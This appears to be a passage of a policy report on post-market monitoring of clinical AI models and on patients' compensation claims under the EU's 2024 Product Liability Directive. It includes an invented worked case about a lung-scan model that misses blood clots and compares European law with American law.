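A developer can retrain a model and compare its results across many customers, but it often cannot see what happened to the patients. A hospital has the patients' records, and its staff know when a new scanner arrives or a department changes how it orders tests. But it may have no statistician to measure the model's performance and no access to the model's internal workings, and sometimes it does not know who developed the model.

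The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that health care leaders watch clinical validation more closely. Some hospital executives also want to settle what suppliers owe them. *'AI is a living organism'* (Dyrda, October 2026) covers the views of chief medical information officers at Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins on suppliers' accountability after launch.

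Businesses worry more about badly designed rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns the FDA that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and health systems, also wants regulators to consider whether their rules are practical for hospitals. The EU has already given developers the main duty to monitor, while the FDA is still collecting views.

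The EU's choice makes sense for faults in the model itself, because they may affect all its users and usually only the developer can fix them. It works less well for local problems. If a hospital's database stops sending blood results to the model, or nurses begin to ignore its alerts, the hospital is best placed to notice.

Whoever monitors a model may also have an interest in the result. A developer wants to sell its product, and a hospital may hesitate to record errors that a patient could later cite in a claim for compensation. Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the most complete data often has a stake in the conclusion. They want it to publish its definitions and assumptions, and outsiders to repeat the analysis where possible, but they do not treat that stake as a reason to reject its evidence.

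### Contracts that send data back

A contract can require a hospital to send the developer each prediction, the model version and the eventual diagnosis. By the earlier calculation, a hospital that checks 50 cases a week needs about 20 weeks to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%. If 20 such hospitals used the same model and pooled their results, they would need just over one week to detect the same rise, provided it affected all of them.

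Pooling can also hide a local failure. If the error rate rises to 7% at only one of the 20 hospitals, the overall rate goes from 5% to 5.1%. By the same calculation, detecting that change would take about 375,000 cases, or roughly seven years. The contract therefore has to require separate results for each hospital. Even then, the affected hospital would need about 20 weeks to detect the rise unless it checked more cases. Pooled results are also harder to interpret if each hospital has trained its own version of the model, as with Epic's second sepsis model.

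Privacy rules limit what hospitals can send to developers. The EU's new permission to use ethnicity data for bias checks applies only if no other party receives or accesses the data. A hospital that relied on this permission could calculate error rates for each group itself and send the developer only the totals. For a small group, even totals might identify someone, so the hospital might have to combine several months of results.

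The contract also needs to cover what the developer does with the data. It could require the developer to give notice of every update, investigate within a fixed number of days when errors pass an agreed level, and restore the previous version if the hospital asks. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small rural hospital probably has to accept the supplier's standard contract. Regulators could help by setting minimum terms for all such contracts.

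A national body could combine reports from hospitals that have no such contract. To compare devices, it would also need to know how often hospitals use each one, just as outsiders need Waymo's freeway miles to judge its repairs.

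## Liability for harm under the European Union's new product law

Monitoring may lead a developer to repair a model, but a patient whom the model has already injured usually has to sue for compensation. Lawyers in Europe long disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, settles that question by including software. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products released that day outside both laws, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

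Software counts as a product whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and whether or not the customer pays. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is not supplied as part of a business. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

To win an ordinary negligence claim, a patient must prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Under the Directive, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Liability does not depend on carelessness, so a developer that tested thoroughly may still have to pay. Patients can still bring negligence claims under national law, including against a hospital.

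### Which harms qualify

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Financial loss on its own |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Privacy breaches or discrimination on their own |
| Damage to property, including property used partly for work | Damage to the defective product itself, or to property used only for work |
| Loss or corruption of private data | Loss of data used even partly for work |

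Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. A patient whose sepsis alarm failed to go off could qualify, but a borrower whom a bank's model wrongly rejected could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of a customer who loses money through an AI agent. Under this law, the seller does not have to compensate the customer for that loss.

Chatbots are a harder case. Someone with a medically recognised psychological injury could argue that a sycophantic chatbot was defective software. But the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude "information" from the definition of a product. The developer could therefore reply that the harm came from the information in the chatbot's answers.

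### How a court judges a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. It can be defective even if it meets its developer's own specification. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, any recall, and any ability to learn after release. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a sepsis alarm would be similar.

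One missed case does not prove a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect a screening model to find every case. The Directive sets no minimum sensitivity, so a court would have to decide whether 97% overall is safe enough, and whether it is still safe enough if sensitivity for one group is 60%.

A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer gains little by writing that its model "may be less accurate for some patients". A clear instruction not to use the model on children would probably give the developer a better defence, because a product's intended purpose affects what people can expect of it.

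### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A developer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does.

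Suppose a hospital buys new scanners in 2029, and an unchanged model begins to miss more tumours. A court must also consider when the product left the developer's control, and this developer still controls the model. The court can therefore ask what safety people were entitled to expect in 2029, and whether the developer should be liable for not supplying an update, even if the developer argues that the model is as safe as it was at handover.

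It is uncertain whether a developer is liable for failing to supply updates that correct drift. In the recitals, the European Union discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, and a developer could argue that drift is different. But the binding article covers any update "necessary to maintain safety", so the patient seems to have the better argument. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a developer that stops supplying them may have to pay if the product becomes unsafe. If the developer supplied an update and the hospital did not install it, the developer is not liable for the lack of that update.

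A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. This could worry a hospital that trains a model on its own records. But if the developer authorises the training, as Epic does for its second sepsis model, the change remains within the developer's control.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, even if the developer did not have it. Lacking data on a group of patients is therefore a poor defence if testing the model on them would have revealed the problem. Outside researchers found the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model with ordinary statistics, so a developer in that position would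 struggle to prove that they were undiscoverable.

A hidden shortcut, such as the traces of image compression that a classifier can learn to use, might once have qualified for the defence, but the defence becomes harder to use as research advances. The article refers to both the time of release and the period of control, while its recital mentions only the period of control. A developer that can still update its model would therefore be unwise to rely on what was unknown at launch.

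Countries may drop this defence. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in June 2026 that Finland's draft law left it out, while nine other countries had chosen to keep it, some with exceptions for particular industries.

### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The developer must then hand over relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, this evidence includes new documents the developer compiles from existing evidence, such as a table of errors by patient group. The Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a patient who sues only the developer must rely on national law to get the hospital's records.

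The court must also presume some facts unless the developer disproves them:

- **A defect**, if the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- **A causal link**, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Either or both**, if proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

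The recitals list machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The AI Act's rule on representative data could count as a mandatory safety rule, so postponing that Act also delays some help for claimants.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a developer releases a model in Germany in March 2027 to detect blood clots in lung scans. It misses 5% of clots in its held-out test and meets its specification. The data contain nobody with severe scoliosis, a curvature of the spine that changes the shape of the chest. During 2028, hospitals report six missed clots in such patients, and the developer changes nothing. In January 2029, the model misses a clot in Clara, who has severe scoliosis. A doctor sends her home, and she suffers lasting heart damage.

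| Question | What Clara must show | What the developer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | She has lasting heart damage | She already had it |
| Defect | The model is less safe for people with scoliosis than the public may expect | Every model misses some clots |
| Causal link | A correct result would have led to treatment in time | The doctor would have sent her home anyway, or treatment would have failed |
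| Undiscoverable defect | Nothing, unless the developer offers evidence | Nobody could have found the problem, which the developer must prove |

Six reports do not give an error rate, because they leave out the clots that the model found. Suppose the court orders disclosure, and the developer's records cover 40 patients with scoliosis and a confirmed clot. If the model missed the clot in 14 of them, or 35%, that is good evidence of a defect, because an error rate of 5% would have produced about two misses.

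The causal link is less certain. If the model worked as well for these patients as for others, it would still miss 5 of every 100 clots instead of 35. The chance that the defect caused Clara's missed clot is therefore about 30/35, or 86%. If prompt treatment would have prevented her heart damage in 80% of such cases, the chance that the defect caused the damage is 0.86 × 0.80, or about 69%. This figure is rough because it is based on only 40 patients.

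National courts often require a high degree of probability, and 69% might not be enough. But if the court accepts that the link is excessively difficult to prove, Clara only has to show that it is likely. She could also argue that heart damage is typical of a missed clot. If the court agreed, it would presume the link once she had proved the defect.

The developer's other defences look weak. The gap in the data existed at release, and the developer could have updated the model at any time since. It could also have discovered the defect by testing the model on people with scoliosis. No contract can limit Clara's claim. If the doctor was also careless, the developer still owes her the same amount, although it may be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

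Clara probably cannot rely on the AI Act's data rules, because the model was on sale before they applied to medical devices. She would have to look for a breach of device law instead.

In a negligence claim, the six reports would be central, because they show that the developer knew of a problem and did nothing. Under the Directive, Clara could win without them if she had other evidence of the defect. They would still help her show that her claim is plausible and that the defect was discoverable.

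### Would the law discourage updates and useful products?

Some developers might prefer to sell models that they cannot update, because the ability to update a model extends their liability. But they would still be liable for defects that existed at release, and they could not repair them. The Directive also reduces one risk of updating, since a court cannot treat an old version as defective merely because a better one exists. Developers may still hesitate to make a large update, because a substantially modified product counts as new and restarts the ten-year period for claims.

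Industry groups have broader objections. The industry federation BDI argues in the lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2026), that the rules tilt the balance against industry, create legal uncertainty and risk abusive claims. The German chambers of commerce expect people to become more willing to sue and note that the law sets no ceiling on compensation (DIHK, *Product liability extended*).

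Supporters can reply that the injuries cost money under any law, and that without compensation the patient bears the cost. Suppose a model reads 100,000 scans a year and its developer pays five patients €200,000 each. That adds €10 to the cost of each scan, which a useful product can probably bear. The objection is stronger for a small developer that cannot get insurance, or for a model whose risks are too uncertain for an insurer to price.

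### Can injured people prove their claims?

Clara must first learn that a model read her scan, and then find enough evidence to make her claim plausible. She may never hear of the six reports. If a disease develops slowly, the hospital may have deleted its logs before the patient learns of the harm. The Directive generally gives claimants three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

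The presumptions help mainly after these first steps. Later claimants may have an easier time because countries must publish final judgments from their higher courts. The recitals also allow a court to find a product defective because another from the same series was. This suits software because every copy of a version is the same. But the first claimant must win without an earlier ruling to rely on, and "excessively difficult" has no precise definition. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may conflict with the Directive.

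### Adoption by member states

A directive generally takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany finished after that count, when its parliament passed the law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft.

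A patient in a country that has missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law cannot sue a private developer under the Directive itself. Courts there will have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### The withdrawn AI liability proposal and American law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's or deployer's fault had caused a system's output. It could have helped people with losses that product law doesn't cover, such as those from discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

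In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive a proposal for AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted new rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari considered the AI Act sufficient. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and does not give injured people a general right to compensation. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the new rules to cover testing and development too. In an interview with Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several members saw a gap in protection when companies' experiments cause harm. Product law is poorly suited to such cases, because a developer can escape liability by proving that it had not yet released the product or put it into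 service.

American product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a patient who claims that a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which brings the claim closer to negligence. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. But American claimants can usually demand far more documents before trial than European claimants can. In the United States, Clara would probably have obtained the six reports more easily, but she might have had to show how the developer could have built a safer model.
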